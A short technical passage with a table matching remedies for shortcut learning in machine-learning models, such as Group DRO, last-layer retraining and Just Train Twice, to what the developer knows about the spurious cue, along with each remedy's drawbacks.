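The best remedy depends mostly on how much the developer knows about the shortcut. A small test set in which the cue is absent or reversed is always worth building, because accuracy on the ordinary test set may fall even when the remedy works.

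| What the developer knows | Suitable remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the cue is, and how to delete it | Remove it from all data | Other cues may take its place |
| The shortcut's value in every training example | Group DRO with strong regularisation, or a balanced subset | Expensive labels; average accuracy usually falls |
| The shortcut's value in a small held-out set | Last-layer retraining, or Just Train Twice if the network has barely learned the core feature | The first fails without a learned core feature; the second needs two training runs |
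| Which part of each input is irrelevant | A penalty on gradients throughout a region | Someone has to draw the masks |
| Only that the core feature should settle the label | Margin control | Results vary with the settings |
| Nothing specific | Search for the cue with attributions or clusters, then use one of the remedies above | The search may find the wrong cue |

Developers who fine-tune a language model can also name the intended feature in the prompt. This takes almost no effort, but it often fails to overcome a much stronger shortcut.
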